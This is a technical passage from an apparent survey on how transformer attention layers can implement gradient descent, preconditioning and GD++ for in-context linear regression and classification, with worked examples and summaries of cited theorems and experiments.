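The layer also produces pairs that don't belong in the regression. The token with the label 2 copies the next input, (0, 1), which pairs the label with a different example's input. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest a second head that sets such tokens to zero by subtracting them from themselves. The query has no next token to copy from, so something also has to remove the position code from its label slot. They argue that the extra pairs are useful in language, where every token can serve as an input whose label is the token after it.

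Von Oswald and colleagues also state the result for softmax attention, which needs larger scores. With one score of 1 and six of 0, the softmax gives the chosen token a weight of only 0.31. Multiplying the query vectors by 10 raises this to 0.9997. In most language models, a token can attend only to earlier tokens, so the copying also has to run in the other direction, from the input to the label's token that follows it.

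In a 2022 experiment, von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network on separate tokens. It reached the loss of one gradient step rather than two, as expected if one layer does the copying. Its first layer had become sensitive to the neighbouring token shortly before the loss fell. They could train this network only with softmax in the first layer, although linear attention is sufficient in the construction.

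### Starting from weights other than zero

In most of the literature, gradient descent starts from W_0 = 0, which is sensible if the tasks' hidden weights average to zero, but often they don't. If typical weights are close to (2, 0), for example, a good learner would start there and use the examples to correct the difference.

The value matrix has a block for the starting weights W_0, so the layer computes the right correction whatever those weights are. Dherin and colleagues use the same block in their account of implicit weight changes and also get one full-batch step from the starting weights. But attention supplies only the change in the prediction, ΔW x, so the query's label slot must already contain −W_0 x, the starting prediction with a minus sign.

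In the running example with W_0 = (2, 0), the starting weights predict 2, 0 and 2 for the three examples, so the values are 0, 1 and 1. With the scores 1, 2 and 3, the query's slot changes by (0 + 2 + 3)/3 = 5/3. If the slot began at −W_0 x = −2, it now holds −1/3, and the prediction is 1/3. One gradient step gives the same prediction, since it changes the weights to (5/3, −2/3). If the slot began at 0, as in the incomplete version, the prediction is −5/3. The true answer is 0, so the incomplete version has a much larger error, although its attention weights are the same.

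Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent*, study the case where the slot stays at zero but the hidden weights have a non-zero mean w⋆. They trained single layers of linear attention on tasks with 10 dimensions and 10 examples, and compared them with one gradient step from w⋆. Adding heads reduced the loss until there were 11, one more than the number of dimensions, and had almost no effect after that, which agrees with their theorem that further heads cannot lower the best achievable loss. Even with enough heads, the layer's loss exceeded the gradient step's by an amount proportional to ‖w⋆‖².

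A calculation suggests why extra heads help without solving the problem. The layer needs to add w⋆ᵀx to the prediction, but attention can only add terms that involve the context. The inputs in these tasks have independent entries with variance 1, so the average of all their squared entries is close to 1. Multiplying that average by w⋆ᵀx gives nearly the missing term. One head can square one of the 10 entries, so this takes 10 heads, plus one for the gradient step. But with 10 examples, the average typically differs from 1 by about 0.14, which leaves an error proportional to ‖w⋆‖². The trained heads may use another method, but this one matches the number of heads and the growth of the gap.

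Xie and colleagues then let the layer start from a guess wᵀx in the query's slot, where w is an additional trained vector. The slot holds the prediction itself because their paper uses the opposite sign convention. With this guess, a single head matched the gradient step. In the reverse experiment, they set w⋆ = 0 and put wrong guesses in the slot, and the gap reappeared.

They also state a theorem that, for infinitely long contexts, if w⋆ is not zero, the gradient of the training loss does not vanish for any non-trivial weights. This is hard to reconcile with the tasks they describe. The labels have no noise, and S approaches the identity matrix as the context grows. One step from zero with η = 1 then recovers the hidden weights exactly, whatever their mean, which brings the loss to its minimum of zero, where the gradient vanishes. The gap therefore seems better explained by short contexts,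 where the starting point still influences the answer.

Standard transformers have other ways to supply the starting prediction. An MLP or an input embedding can apply the same linear map to every token, subtracting W_0 x from its label slot. The query's slot then holds −W_0 x and the context slots hold y_i − W_0 x_i, so the attention layer can use the construction for W_0 = 0 unchanged. An MLP after the attention layer can also add the missing term. Xie and colleagues point to earlier work on a linear version of such a block, where the starting weights are learned during training. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) proves a multi-layer version that can start from any weights.

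Xie and colleagues also tested the idea on two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, by asking them to rate how similar two sentences were. Adding initial guesses from a small separate model to the prompt reduced the error in every condition. This only weakly supports the theory, because the guesses contain information about the answer and would improve any method that used them.

### A gradient step in a standard transformer

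The gradient step of Akyürek and colleagues, which uses one example at a time, works in a standard transformer with softmax, MLPs and normalisation, but it takes a much longer construction. For a single label, with the weights as a column vector w, the update is

w′ = w − 2α (x_i (wᵀx_i − y_i) + λ w),

where α is the step size and λ the strength of a penalty on large weights. Inputs and labels are in separate tokens. The proof breaks the update down into nine operations, each of which takes one layer. The table follows them for the first example of the running problem, (1, 0) with label 2, starting from w = (0, 0) with α = 1/2 and λ = 0.

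| Layer | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copy the input x_i into the label's token | (1, 0) |
| 2 | Compute the prediction wᵀx_i | 0 |
| 3 | Subtract the label | −2 |
| 4 | Multiply the error by x_i | (−2, 0) |
| 5 | Write the starting weights w into the token | (0, 0) |
| 6 | Add λw to the result of layer 4 | (−2, 0) |
| 7 | Compute the new weights w′ | (2, 0) |
| 8 | Copy w′ into the query's token | (2, 0) |
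| 9 | Compute the prediction w′ᵀx for the query (1, 2) | 2 |

The answer is 2 and not 1 as before, because this step fits only the first example, while Proposition 1 averages over all three.

In this construction, attention only moves information. Position codes and very large scores make each token attend to one chosen token. The MLP does the arithmetic, and for products it relies on the curvature of its activation function. Akyürek and colleagues use the GeLU function, a smooth relative of max(0, a), which behaves like a/2 + a²/√(2π) near zero. It follows that

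√(π/2) · (GeLU(a + b) − GeLU(a) − GeLU(b)) ≈ a b

for small a and b. With 0.1 and 0.2, the formula gives 0.0195 instead of 0.02. Making both numbers ten times smaller reduces the relative error about a hundredfold, so the network can shrink its inputs before multiplying and enlarge the result afterwards. When a layer only has to add, it shifts the inputs far into the range where GeLU is almost a straight line. A similar trick with large padding entries gets the numbers through the normalisation nearly unchanged.

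Linear attention needs none of this, because it already multiplies values by dot products of keys and queries. The construction of von Oswald and colleagues is therefore exact and takes a single layer for all the examples. But the longer chain uses standard components, can start from any w because it stores the weights explicitly in a token, and does not assume that inputs and labels arrive together.

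The main drawback is depth, which grows in proportion to the number of examples. At nine layers per example, 40 examples would require 360 layers. The networks that Akyürek and colleagues trained in 2022 received 40 examples but had at most 16 layers, so they can't have run this chain through the whole prompt, although a more compact version might exist.

### The first step for classification

Language models predict a probability for each possible next token, and their training uses the cross-entropy loss instead of the squared error. For an example whose label y_i is a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, this loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. A linear classifier computes the probabilities as softmax(W x_i). (This softmax acts on the output and has nothing to do with the one in attention.) The gradient step on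 n examples is

ΔW = (η/n) Σ_i (y_i − softmax(W x_i)) x_iᵀ.

The formula matches least squares except that probabilities replace the linear prediction. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, prove that one layer of linear attention can take this step if it starts from W = 0. All C classes then have the probability 1/C for every example, and the scores of the classes for the query x after the step are

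(η/n) Σ_i (y_i − 1/C) (x_iᵀ x).

The term with 1/C adds the same number to the score of every class. A softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the layer can drop this term without changing the softmax's output. This leaves (η/n) Σ_i y_i (x_iᵀ x), the same sum as in the first least-squares step from zero.

Suppose the three inputs of the running example belong to the classes A, B and A. With η = 1, the query (1, 2) gets a score of (1 + 3)/3 = 4/3 for A and 2/3 for B, so the probability of A is 0.66. The exact gradient gives scores of 1/3 for A and −1/3 for B, and the same probability.

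The second step is harder because it needs the new probabilities for every context example. In the running example, the probability of the correct class is now 0.66 for examples 1 and 3 and still 0.5 for example 2, so the errors for examples 1, 2 and 3 are 0.34, 0.5 and 0.34. Computing the probabilities requires a softmax over each token's own scores, which linear attention cannot compute. For least squares, a layer can subtract each correction from the label and needs no other record of earlier steps, because the residual changes linearly with the weights. For cross-entropy, the label slot is too small. The token has to store the label and the accumulated scores separately, and a nonlinear component such as an MLP has to turn the scores into probabilities before each step. The first step has the same problem if the weights don't start at zero.

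Applying a stack of the layers from Proposition 1 to a classification prompt would still produce a gradient method, but for the squared error with the class labels as targets. After one step, the entry for class A in the third example's slot is 0, so the next layer would have nothing left to correct there, even though the cross-entropy error is still 0.34.

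## Stacking and looping layers to take several steps

For least squares, the layer from Proposition 1 replaces the context labels with residuals, which a second copy of the layer can use as labels to compute the next gradient step. The same layer can therefore be stacked or looped to take several steps.

### K layers equal K steps

Let W_k be the weights after k steps of gradient descent from W_0 = 0. Von Oswald and colleagues stated that their layer can be stacked so that, after k layers, context token j is (x_j, y_j − W_k x_j) and the query token is (x, −W_k x). *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning* proves this formally by induction.

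For k = 0, the claim just describes the prompt. Suppose it holds after k layers. Since W_0 = 0, the value matrix only reverses the sign of the label slot, so the value of example i is −(y_i − W_k x_i). The scores are still x_iᵀ x_j, because no layer changes the inputs. The next layer therefore adds

−(η/N) Σ_i (y_i − W_k x_i) (x_iᵀ x_j) = −ΔW x_j

to the label slot of token j, where ΔW is the gradient step from W_k. A context slot becomes y_j − W_k x_j − ΔW x_j = y_j − W_(k+1) x_j, and the query's slot becomes −W_(k+1) x. This is the claim for k + 1.

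The network represents W_k only through the residuals. The same layer can also be repeated for other starting weights, because the block W_0 in the value matrix then adds the starting prediction back at every layer.

The running example, with η = 1, develops as follows.

| Layers | Context label slots | Implied weights | Prediction for (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, −1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | 1, −1, 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
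| 2 | 2/3, −2/3, 0 | (4/3, −1/3) | 2/3 |
| 3 | 4/9, −4/9, 0 | (14/9, −5/9) | 4/9 |

The true answer is 0, so from the first layer onwards each further layer reduces the error to 2/3 of its previous size.

### How depth grows with the condition number

The factor 2/3 comes from the curvature. When the labels are exactly W⋆ x_i, the gradient step from W_k is η (W⋆ − W_k) S, and the remaining error after k steps is

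W⋆ − W_k = W⋆ (I − ηS)^k.

In a direction where S has the eigenvalue λ, each layer multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ. The eigenvalues in the example are 1 and 1/3, so the factors are 0 and 2/3. The initial error (2, −1) is the sum of ½·(1, 1), in the steep direction, and (3/2)·(1, −1), in the flat one. The first layer removes the steep part, and the later layers continue to shrink the flat part. The prediction for the query (1, 2) gets worse at first because the two parts contribute 3/2 and −3/2, which cancel until the first layer removes the steep part.

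In general, with η equal to 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, the slowest factor is 1 − 1/κ. Since (1 − 1/κ)^K is at most e^(−K/κ), it takes no more than

K = κ ln(1/ε)

layers to reduce the error in every direction to a fraction ε. For κ = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is about 460 layers. A somewhat larger step, 2 divided by the sum of the largest and smallest eigenvalues, overshoots in the steepest direction by as much as it falls short in the flattest. The factor is then (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) in size, and about 230 layers are enough. Extra accuracy is relatively cheap, because making ε ten times smaller only adds a fixed number of layers, while doubling κ roughly doubles the depth.

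Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* that the network can stop before reaching its full depth on some prompts, once the context residuals are small enough. Small residuals guarantee a small error on the query, as long as the examples vary enough in the query's direction.

### Separate layers or one looped layer

The induction uses the same weights in every layer. A looped transformer, which applies one layer many times, can therefore run gradient descent for any number of steps with the parameters of a single layer. A network with separate weights for each layer can also use a different step size at each step.

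In the running example, two layers are enough if the first uses η = 1 and the second η = 3. The first removes the error in the direction with eigenvalue 1, and the second removes it in the direction with eigenvalue 1/3, since 1 − 3·(1/3) = 0. Gradient descent would diverge if it repeatedly used a step size of 3, which is above the stability limit of 2, but here that step is taken only once, after the first layer has removed the error in the steeper direction.

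When the eigenvalues are known only to lie in some range, the best step sizes come from Chebyshev polynomials, which stay as small as possible over an interval. Gatmiry and colleagues use them to prove that a number of layers proportional to √κ ln(1/ε) is enough to reach an error of ε. For κ = 100 and an error of one per cent, the standard Chebyshev bound, about ½√κ ln(2/ε), gives 27 layers instead of 230. They also prove that the dependence on √κ is unavoidable for layers that leave the inputs unchanged. Layers that rewrite more of the token can reach the same error in about log κ layers, using the Newton-type methods described in a later section.

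The faster schedule is less robust. If a new prompt has a direction with eigenvalue 2/3, halfway between the two values that the step sizes 1 and 3 were chosen for, these two layers leave 1/3 of the original error in that direction, while two loops with η = 1 leave only 1/9. Gatmiry and colleagues construct a training distribution for which some choice of separate weights for each layer minimises the training loss, but the loss on prompts with other curvatures has a lower bound that grows ninefold with each layer. For looped models, they prove that the minimiser generalises to other curvatures in nearly the same range, provided that the training prompts include enough large curvatures in every direction.

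The negative result is a worst case, and training might not find those weights. In the 2024 experiments, however, looped models performed better when the scale of the inputs differed slightly from the few scales used in training, and the difference was largest with the fewest training scales. Looped models also needed about as many loops as the other networks needed layers.

Separate weights had a clearer advantage in the 2022 experiments of von Oswald and colleagues, where five separate layers achieved a lower loss than one layer looped ten times. Both networks had learned GD++, a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs between steps. The next section covers this method.

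### What training does to a looped layer

Sharing weights makes multi-step training easier to analyse, because there is only one layer to optimise. Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, studied looped linear attention with Gaussian inputs. They fixed most blocks of the weights and trained only a matrix A, which multiplies the gradient, and a vector u, which could disturb it. At the lowest training loss, u is zero and A is close to the inverse of the inputs' covariance, so every loop takes a gradient step. If the covariance is the identity, this is nearly plain gradient descent with step size η = 1.

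Training also provably gets close to this optimum when the covariance is the identity and u stays at zero. The training loss isn't convex in A, so training could in principle stall at a poor solution. The proof rules this out by showing that the gradient can't become small while the loss is still large.

The theorem about the optimum requires prompts with at least 64 L² d⁴ 16^L examples, where d is the number of dimensions and L is the number of loops. For ten dimensions and two loops, that is about 655 million examples. This seems to be a weakness of the proof rather than of the models, since in the accompanying experiments with five-dimensional inputs, A came close to the identity even with fewer than five examples.

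Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, raised the more basic objection that the loss guaranteed by the convergence theorem is higher than the loss a single gradient step achieves, so the theorem did not show that looping helps. With sharper estimates, they proved that looping does help when the number of loops is proportional to log d and the number of examples is only slightly larger than d. *Bypassing the Exponential Dependency* (2024) had already shown that looped models can carry out multi-step descent with a reasonable number of examples if the condition number is small.

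How much extra loops help depends on the prompts. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, analysed looped linear attention in the limit of many dimensions and examples. For inputs with no preferred direction, training from zero leads to exactly the loss of L gradient steps with the best fixed step size. But more loops help only if the context is short, because with a long context and the same covariance in every prompt, a single step with the right matrix A solves the problem. If the covariance changes from prompt to prompt, no fixed A works for all of them, and more loops help at any context length.

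These proofs all concern linear attention without normalisation. *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (2026) includes normalisation and lets training change every block of the weights, but it studies a different algorithm. The power method finds the direction of largest curvature by repeatedly multiplying a vector by a matrix. The analysis assumes that training starts with the two relevant blocks proportional to the identity and all others at zero.

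### Repeating a layer trained for one step

A layer that takes the best possible single step may increase the loss when it is repeated. In 2022, von Oswald and colleagues trained one layer of linear attention for a single pass and then applied it many times, and the loss quickly diverged. Ordinary gradient descent also diverged with the step size that was best for one step. After they multiplied every update by 0.75, both methods reduced the loss steadily over 50 steps, and their losses matched.

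A rough calculation shows why damping helps when steps are repeated. Most of the experiments used ten examples in ten dimensions, with input entries drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The best single step size is then about 1.5, which is stable only if the largest eigenvalue of S is below about 1.3. That eigenvalue is close to 1 on a typical prompt but above 1.3 on some. A single step barely overshoots on those prompts, so one-step training barely penalizes it. When the step is repeated, the overshoot grows each time, until a few prompts dominate the average loss. Damping reduces the step size to about 1.1, which raises the eigenvalue limit to nearly 1.8.

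After L loops, the squared error in a direction with eigenvalue λ is proportional to (1 − ηλ)^(2L). If ηλ exceeds 2, this error grows with L, so training with more loops moves the best step size towards one that can be repeated without diverging. This fits a 2024 experiment in Gatmiry and colleagues' paper on learning multi-step descent. Models trained with only two or five loops kept improving when they ran for many more loops at test time, including on inputs with a different covariance. That is good evidence that the models learned an iterative method, because a formula learned only for two or five steps would not be expected to improve with more. The paper's theorem for changed inputs requires the new covariance to stay below twice the old one in every direction, which is the same stability limit.

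### What a causal mask changes

So far, every context token could attend to every other. Most language models use a causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In a single layer, the mask doesn't change the query's prediction, because the query comes last and can still attend to all the labels. From the second layer on, however, the query uses residuals that the context tokens computed from incomplete information. The first example's residual depends only on its own label, the second's depends on the first two labels, and so on. Each position j therefore has its own implied weights w_j, and the stack no longer follows gradient descent on the whole batch.

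The order of the examples then affects the answer. Suppose the second and third examples of the running problem swap places, so the inputs arrive as (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1).

| Layers | Prediction with full attention | Prediction with a causal mask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 4/9 |
| 3 | 4/9 | −5/27 |
| Limit | 0 | −1/2 |

*CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning* identifies the limit. With a small enough step size, all the context residuals still go to zero, but the implied weights at successive positions obey

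w_(j+1) = w_j + (y_(j+1) − w_j x_(j+1)) x_(j+1)ᵀ / ‖x_(j+1)‖².

This is the delta rule, with a write strength that fits each new example exactly. An infinitely deep causal stack gives the same result as one pass through the examples, one at a time. When the examples are reordered, the weights go from (2, 0) to (3/2, −1/2) to (3/2, −1). Each of the last two updates undoes the exact fit to the previous example, although that example's own slot contains zero. In the original order, the limit happens to be correct because the first two inputs are orthogonal and already determine the answer.

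The paper's title slightly overstates the result for noiseless data. In the paper's simulations, the limit approached the true weights when the inputs had mean zero, but in 16 dimensions it took over 100 examples to bring the squared error below 0.01. Convergence was slower when the inputs had a non-zero mean. With noisy labels, the weights would keep moving in response to the latest example, because the step size never shrinks.

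The 2023 experiments in the same paper compared full attention among the examples with a causal mask in trained 24-layer softmax transformers. On linear regression with 40 examples, the error was 0.0025 with full attention and 0.016 with the mask. When all layers shared their weights, the errors were 0.0086 and 0.19. Language models also did better with full attention. The largest T5 model tested scored 39.5 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with full attention over the prompt and 30.5 per cent with a causal mask. These results agree with the theory but do not establish it as the explanation, since full attention gives the early tokens more information whatever algorithm the network uses. The theorem also covers only one setting of the weights, and other weights may do better under the same mask.

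*In-Context Learning behaves as a greedy layer-wise gradient descent algorithm* notes that many comparisons between in-context learning and gradient descent omit the causal mask. More recently, *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* derives multi-step descent for a stack of causal softmax heads, in an idealised limit where every token has a very long context. Each token's average over earlier examples then equals the population average, so all positions take the same step. The early tokens of an actual prompt are far from this limit. The paper's eight-layer simulation is also a weak test, because its step size of 0.01 hardly changes the residuals between layers unless the curvature is large.

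### Taking the steps in generated tokens

A language model can also gain computing steps by writing intermediate results before its answer (chain of thought). Huang and colleagues use this to run gradient descent with a single layer of linear attention. The layer takes in the examples and the current weight vector, and generates a new token containing the weights after one more step. This token joins the sequence, and the layer runs again.

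Each token has four parts, for an input, a label, a weight vector and a marker. An example is (x_i, y_i, 0, 0), and a weight token is (0, 0, w, 1). The product of the key and query matrices is set so that the score between example i and the latest weight token is

wᵀx_i − y_i,

the prediction minus the label. The value of example i is −η x_i, placed in the weight part of the token. Dividing the sum by N and adding it to the current weights gives

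w − (η/N) Σ_i (wᵀx_i − y_i) x_i,

which is exactly one gradient step. Compared with Proposition 1, the roles are reversed: the score now carries the error and the value carries the input. Earlier weight tokens contribute nothing, because their input part is zero. In the running example, the layer would write (1, 0), then (4/3, −1/3), then (14/9, −5/9).

This arrangement avoids the problem with the causal mask because the examples never need updating and every weight token comes after all of them. The number of steps doesn't depend on the number of layers, but each step requires another run of the network. The output is the weight vector itself, so predicting a label takes one more multiplication.

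Without intermediate tokens, this layer can do no better than one gradient step with η = N/(N + d + 1). On average, that leaves a fraction (d + 1)/(N + d + 1) of the squared error in the weights, or 35 per cent for 20 examples in ten dimensions. Huang and colleagues prove that a number of steps proportional to log d makes the error very small if N is slightly larger than d. They also prove that training converges to approximately these weights if it starts with the irrelevant blocks at zero and a compatible structure in the relevant ones. In their experiments, training from random weights produced the same pattern, and the error was close to zero after ten or more generated steps.

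The network discovers less on its own than it may appear to, because its training data include the correct sequence of gradient descent weights for every prompt. It learns to predict the next entry, and so to imitate an algorithm that has already been run, whereas the looped models were given only the final answer. At test time, the network must work from its own outputs, so small errors could build up from step to step. Huang and colleagues prove that these errors stay under control, even with more steps than in training and for inputs with a different covariance, as long as the eigenvalues of that covariance are not too close to zero or to the stability limit 2/η.

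## Preconditioning: rescaling the step and the inputs

Plain gradient descent is slow when the loss curves much more in some directions than in others, because one step size has to suit them all. An attention layer can speed it up by multiplying the gradient by a matrix (a preconditioner) that lengthens the step in flatter directions, or by transforming the inputs so that the curvature becomes more even. The preconditioner is part of the trained weights, so it is the same for every prompt, while the transformation of the inputs depends on the prompt's examples.

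### A matrix between keys and queries

In the layer from Proposition 1, the product W_Kᵀ W_Q has an identity matrix in its upper left block, which makes the score of tokens i and j equal to x_iᵀ x_j. If a matrix A replaces that identity, the score becomes x_iᵀ A x_j. The step size can then be part of A, so P only has to divide by N. Lemma 1 of Ahn and colleagues states that a stack of such layers, with a matrix A_k in each, carries out preconditioned gradient descent from W_0 = 0:

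W_(k+1) = W_k − ∇L(W_k) A_k.

(They write the weights as a column, so their matrix stands on the left. The two versions agree if A_k is symmetric.)

The proof is the same induction as for plain stacking, except that the next layer now adds

−(1/N) Σ_i (y_i − W_k x_i) (x_iᵀ A_k x_j) = ∇L(W_k) A_k x_j

to the label slot of token j. A context slot therefore changes from y_j − W_k x_j to y_j − W_(k+1) x_j, and the query's slot from −W_k x to −W_(k+1) x.

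If the labels contain no noise, the gradient at W_k is −(W⋆ − W_k) S, so each layer multiplies the remaining error by a matrix:

W⋆ − W_(k+1) = (W⋆ − W_k)(I − S A_k).

If A_k is the inverse of S, one layer removes the whole error. In the running example, the inverse has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2). The first gradient is (−1, 0), so the step is (1, 0) A_k = (2, −1), which equals the hidden weights. The scores of the query (1, 2) with the three examples change from 1, 2 and 3 to 0, 3 and 3, and the prediction is (2·0 − 1·3 + 1·3)/3 = 0, the true answer.

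This works only because we chose A for that prompt. Suppose the third input is (1, −1) instead of (1, 1), and the same hidden weights give it the label 3. The steep and flat directions then swap. The same layer now takes its longest step in the steepest direction, where it multiplies the error by −2, and the loss rises from 2.3 to 9.0. A layer with fixed weights cannot invert S for each new prompt, so A can only be chosen to suit the distribution of prompts.

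### The best fixed matrix

Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with covariance Σ, whose eigenvalues are λ_1, …, λ_d, and the hidden weights are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. According to Theorem 1 of Ahn and colleagues, the A with the lowest average error for one layer then has the same eigenvectors as Σ, and its eigenvalues are

a_i = 1 / ( ((N+1)/N) λ_i + (1/N) Σ_k λ_k ).

A short calculation shows where the formula comes from. In coordinates along the eigenvectors of Σ, one step from zero gives the weights W⋆ S A, and its average squared error in direction i is

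1 − 2 a_i E[S_ii] + a_i² Σ_k E[S_ki²],

where E is the average over prompts. For Gaussian inputs, E[S_ii] = λ_i and E[S_ii²] = λ_i² + 2λ_i²/N, while E[S_ki²] = λ_k λ_i/N for any other direction k. The error is a quadratic function of a_i. Its minimum is at a_i = λ_i / Σ_k E[S_ki²], which simplifies to the formula above.

With 20 examples and curvatures of 4 and 1, the entries are about 0.225 and 0.769, compared with 0.25 and 1 for the inverse of Σ. The table also includes plain gradient descent with its best single step size for these prompts, about 0.234.

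| Curvature | Entry in the inverse of Σ | Best entry | Error left by the inverse | Error left by the best matrix | Error left by plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.769 | 30% | 23% | 60% |

The inverse of Σ would be the right choice if S were equal to Σ, but with 20 examples S is only a rough estimate. The curvature in each direction varies from prompt to prompt. S also has off-diagonal entries, so the hidden weights in one direction distort the estimate for another. Longer steps amplify both errors, so the best matrix produces shorter steps than the inverse of Σ. The distortion matters most in flat directions, where the signal is weak compared with the interference from steep ones. The entry for curvature 1 is therefore 23 per cent smaller than in the inverse, while the entry for curvature 4 is only 10 per cent smaller. With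 more examples, both entries approach their values in the inverse.

The shrinkage also depends on how the hidden weights are distributed. In *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) assume that the hidden weights have covariance Σ⁻¹, so flat directions have larger weights and every direction contributes equally to the labels. Rescaling the inputs then makes all directions alike, and the best matrix is Σ⁻¹ times a single factor. In the example, the factor is 20/23, which gives entries of 0.217 and 0.870.

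A fixed matrix A can increase the error when the input covariance changes. Bordelon and colleagues consider looped layers trained on long contexts with one covariance Σ, where A becomes Σ⁻¹. When these layers are tested on another covariance Σ′, each one multiplies the error by I − Σ′Σ⁻¹. If the curvature triples in every direction, each layer multiplies the error by −2, so a deeper network does worse. In their simulations, the error grew at all depths as they rotated the covariance away from the one used in training.

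### The best single step size

If all the eigenvalues of Σ are 1, the theorem reduces to plain gradient descent, and setting λ_i = 1 in the formula gives the step size already quoted for a single layer:

η = 1 / ((N+1)/N + d/N) = N/(N + d + 1).

Since the squared error is 1 − 2η + η²(N + d + 1)/N, this step leaves the fraction

1 − N/(N + d + 1) = (d + 1)/(N + d + 1).

When N and d are both large and N/d = α, the fraction approaches 1/(1 + α). The general formula of Bordelon and colleagues gives the same limit, although they write it as 1/(1 + α)² in their text.

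Noisy labels call for a smaller step. If the noise has variance σ², it adds η²σ²/N to the error in each direction. Mahankali and colleagues express the best step size as a ratio of two averages, which works out as

η = N/(N + d + 1 + σ²).

So noise with variance σ² has the same effect as σ² extra dimensions. With 20 examples in ten dimensions, noise with σ = 3 reduces the best step from 0.645 to 0.5 and raises the remaining squared error from 35 to 50 per cent. The best predictor here is ridge regression with a penalty of σ². Mahankali and colleagues show that minimising the training loss amounts to bringing the layer's implied weights as close as possible to the ridge solution. One linear layer can't match that solution exactly, because ridge regression needs the inverse of a matrix computed from the prompt's inputs and the layer can only add up products of inputs and labels.

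### GD++: changing the inputs

So far the layers have left the inputs alone. In 2022 von Oswald and colleagues found that their trained multi-layer networks outperformed plain gradient descent by changing them, and named the method GD++. It needs two changes to the weights of Proposition 1:

W_V = [I, 0; W_0, −I],

P = [−γI, 0; 0, (η/N) I].

The value of example i is now (x_i, W_0 x_i − y_i), so it also contains the input. The layer updates the label slots as before, and at the same time changes every input, including the query's, to

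x_j − γ Σ_i x_i (x_iᵀ x_j) = (I − γXXᵀ) x_j,

where X is the matrix with the context inputs as its columns, so XXᵀ = N S. One head does both jobs.

The change does not spoil the regression problem. If H = I − γXXᵀ is invertible, then W⋆ x = (W⋆ H⁻¹)(H x), so the old labels are still a linear function of the new inputs, with different hidden weights. The query goes through the same transformation and keeps its correct answer. But the curvature changes. An eigenvalue λ of XXᵀ becomes

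λ(1 − γλ)²,

which reduces large eigenvalues more than small ones, provided γ is not too big.

In the running example, the eigenvalues of XXᵀ are 3 and 1. With γ = 0.2 they become 3·0.4² = 0.48 and 1·0.8² = 0.64, so the condition number falls from 3 to 4/3. The inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) become (0.6, −0.2), (−0.2, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.4), and the query becomes (0.2, 1). If the first layer makes only this change and the second takes a gradient step with η = 5.36, the error in each direction shrinks by a factor of seven. The implied weights are (2.14, −1.29).

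The same two layers work equally well on the prompt whose third input is (1, −1), where the fixed matrix A made things worse. The steep direction in that prompt is (1, −1), and the layer shrinks it because it computes XXᵀ from the examples. GD++ thus adapts to the directions in a prompt, but γ is fixed and has to suit the scale of the inputs. With γ = 1/3, the original example would lose its steep direction, since 1 − γλ = 0, and later layers could not recover it.

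Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, prove that GD++ can reach an error of ε in a number of layers proportional to log κ + log log(1/ε). Their proof sets γ in each layer to 1/(3λ), where λ is the largest eigenvalue at that layer. The largest eigenvalue then falls to 4/9 of its value, while very small ones hardly change, so a large condition number shrinks by a factor of about 9/4 per layer. Once the condition number is close to 1, at 1 + e, the next layer brings it to about 1 + ¾e². When the eigenvalues are nearly equal, a single gradient step brings the error down to ε.

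| Layers that change the inputs | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition number | 100 | 20.2 | 4.4 | 1.40 | 1.07 | 1.003 |

Eight such layers followed by one gradient step, nine layers in total, leave 0.2 per cent of the error. Even with Chebyshev step sizes, gradient descent needed 27 layers to reach one per cent. With fixed inputs, K layers can only multiply the error by a polynomial of degree K in the curvature, so the lower bound proportional to √κ applies. In GD++, the curvature becomes a polynomial in the original curvature, and its degree triples with each layer, which is a rate typical of Newton's method.

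### GD++ in trained networks

In 2022, von Oswald and colleagues found good evidence for GD++ in small linear networks. They matched a trained five-layer network by tuning only ten numbers, an η and a γ for each layer. In looped two-layer networks, the learned γ fell from 0.179 for prompts of 10 examples to 0.029 for prompts of 100. The theory requires γ to decrease because XXᵀ is a sum over the examples, so it grows with their number.

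Training can also produce both kinds of preconditioning together. In 2023 Ahn and colleagues trained three-layer networks on inputs with unequal variances, with both the matrix A and the change to the inputs learned freely. A became nearly proportional to Σ⁻¹, and the inputs changed as in GD++. The gradient steps were small in the first layer and large in the last, which makes sense if the network evens out the curvature before it takes large gradient steps.

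In 2024 experiments by Vladymyrov and colleagues, with 20 noiseless examples in ten dimensions, trained GD++ networks had a loss of 1.77 with one layer, 0.34 with two, 0.019 with three and 0.0001 with four. The formula for the best single step predicts 10·11/31 = 3.55 for one layer, twice the reported value, so the reported losses seem to include a factor of 1/2.

Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, trained linear transformers to fill in a missing block of a matrix, a task that includes regression as the case of a single missing entry. They pruned and rounded the trained weights until one head and three numbers per layer remained, and the result was the GD++ update. This update matched the original network's internal values with a mean squared difference below 0.0006. The same rule appeared when they restricted the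 keys to a few dimensions and when each head could see only part of the data.

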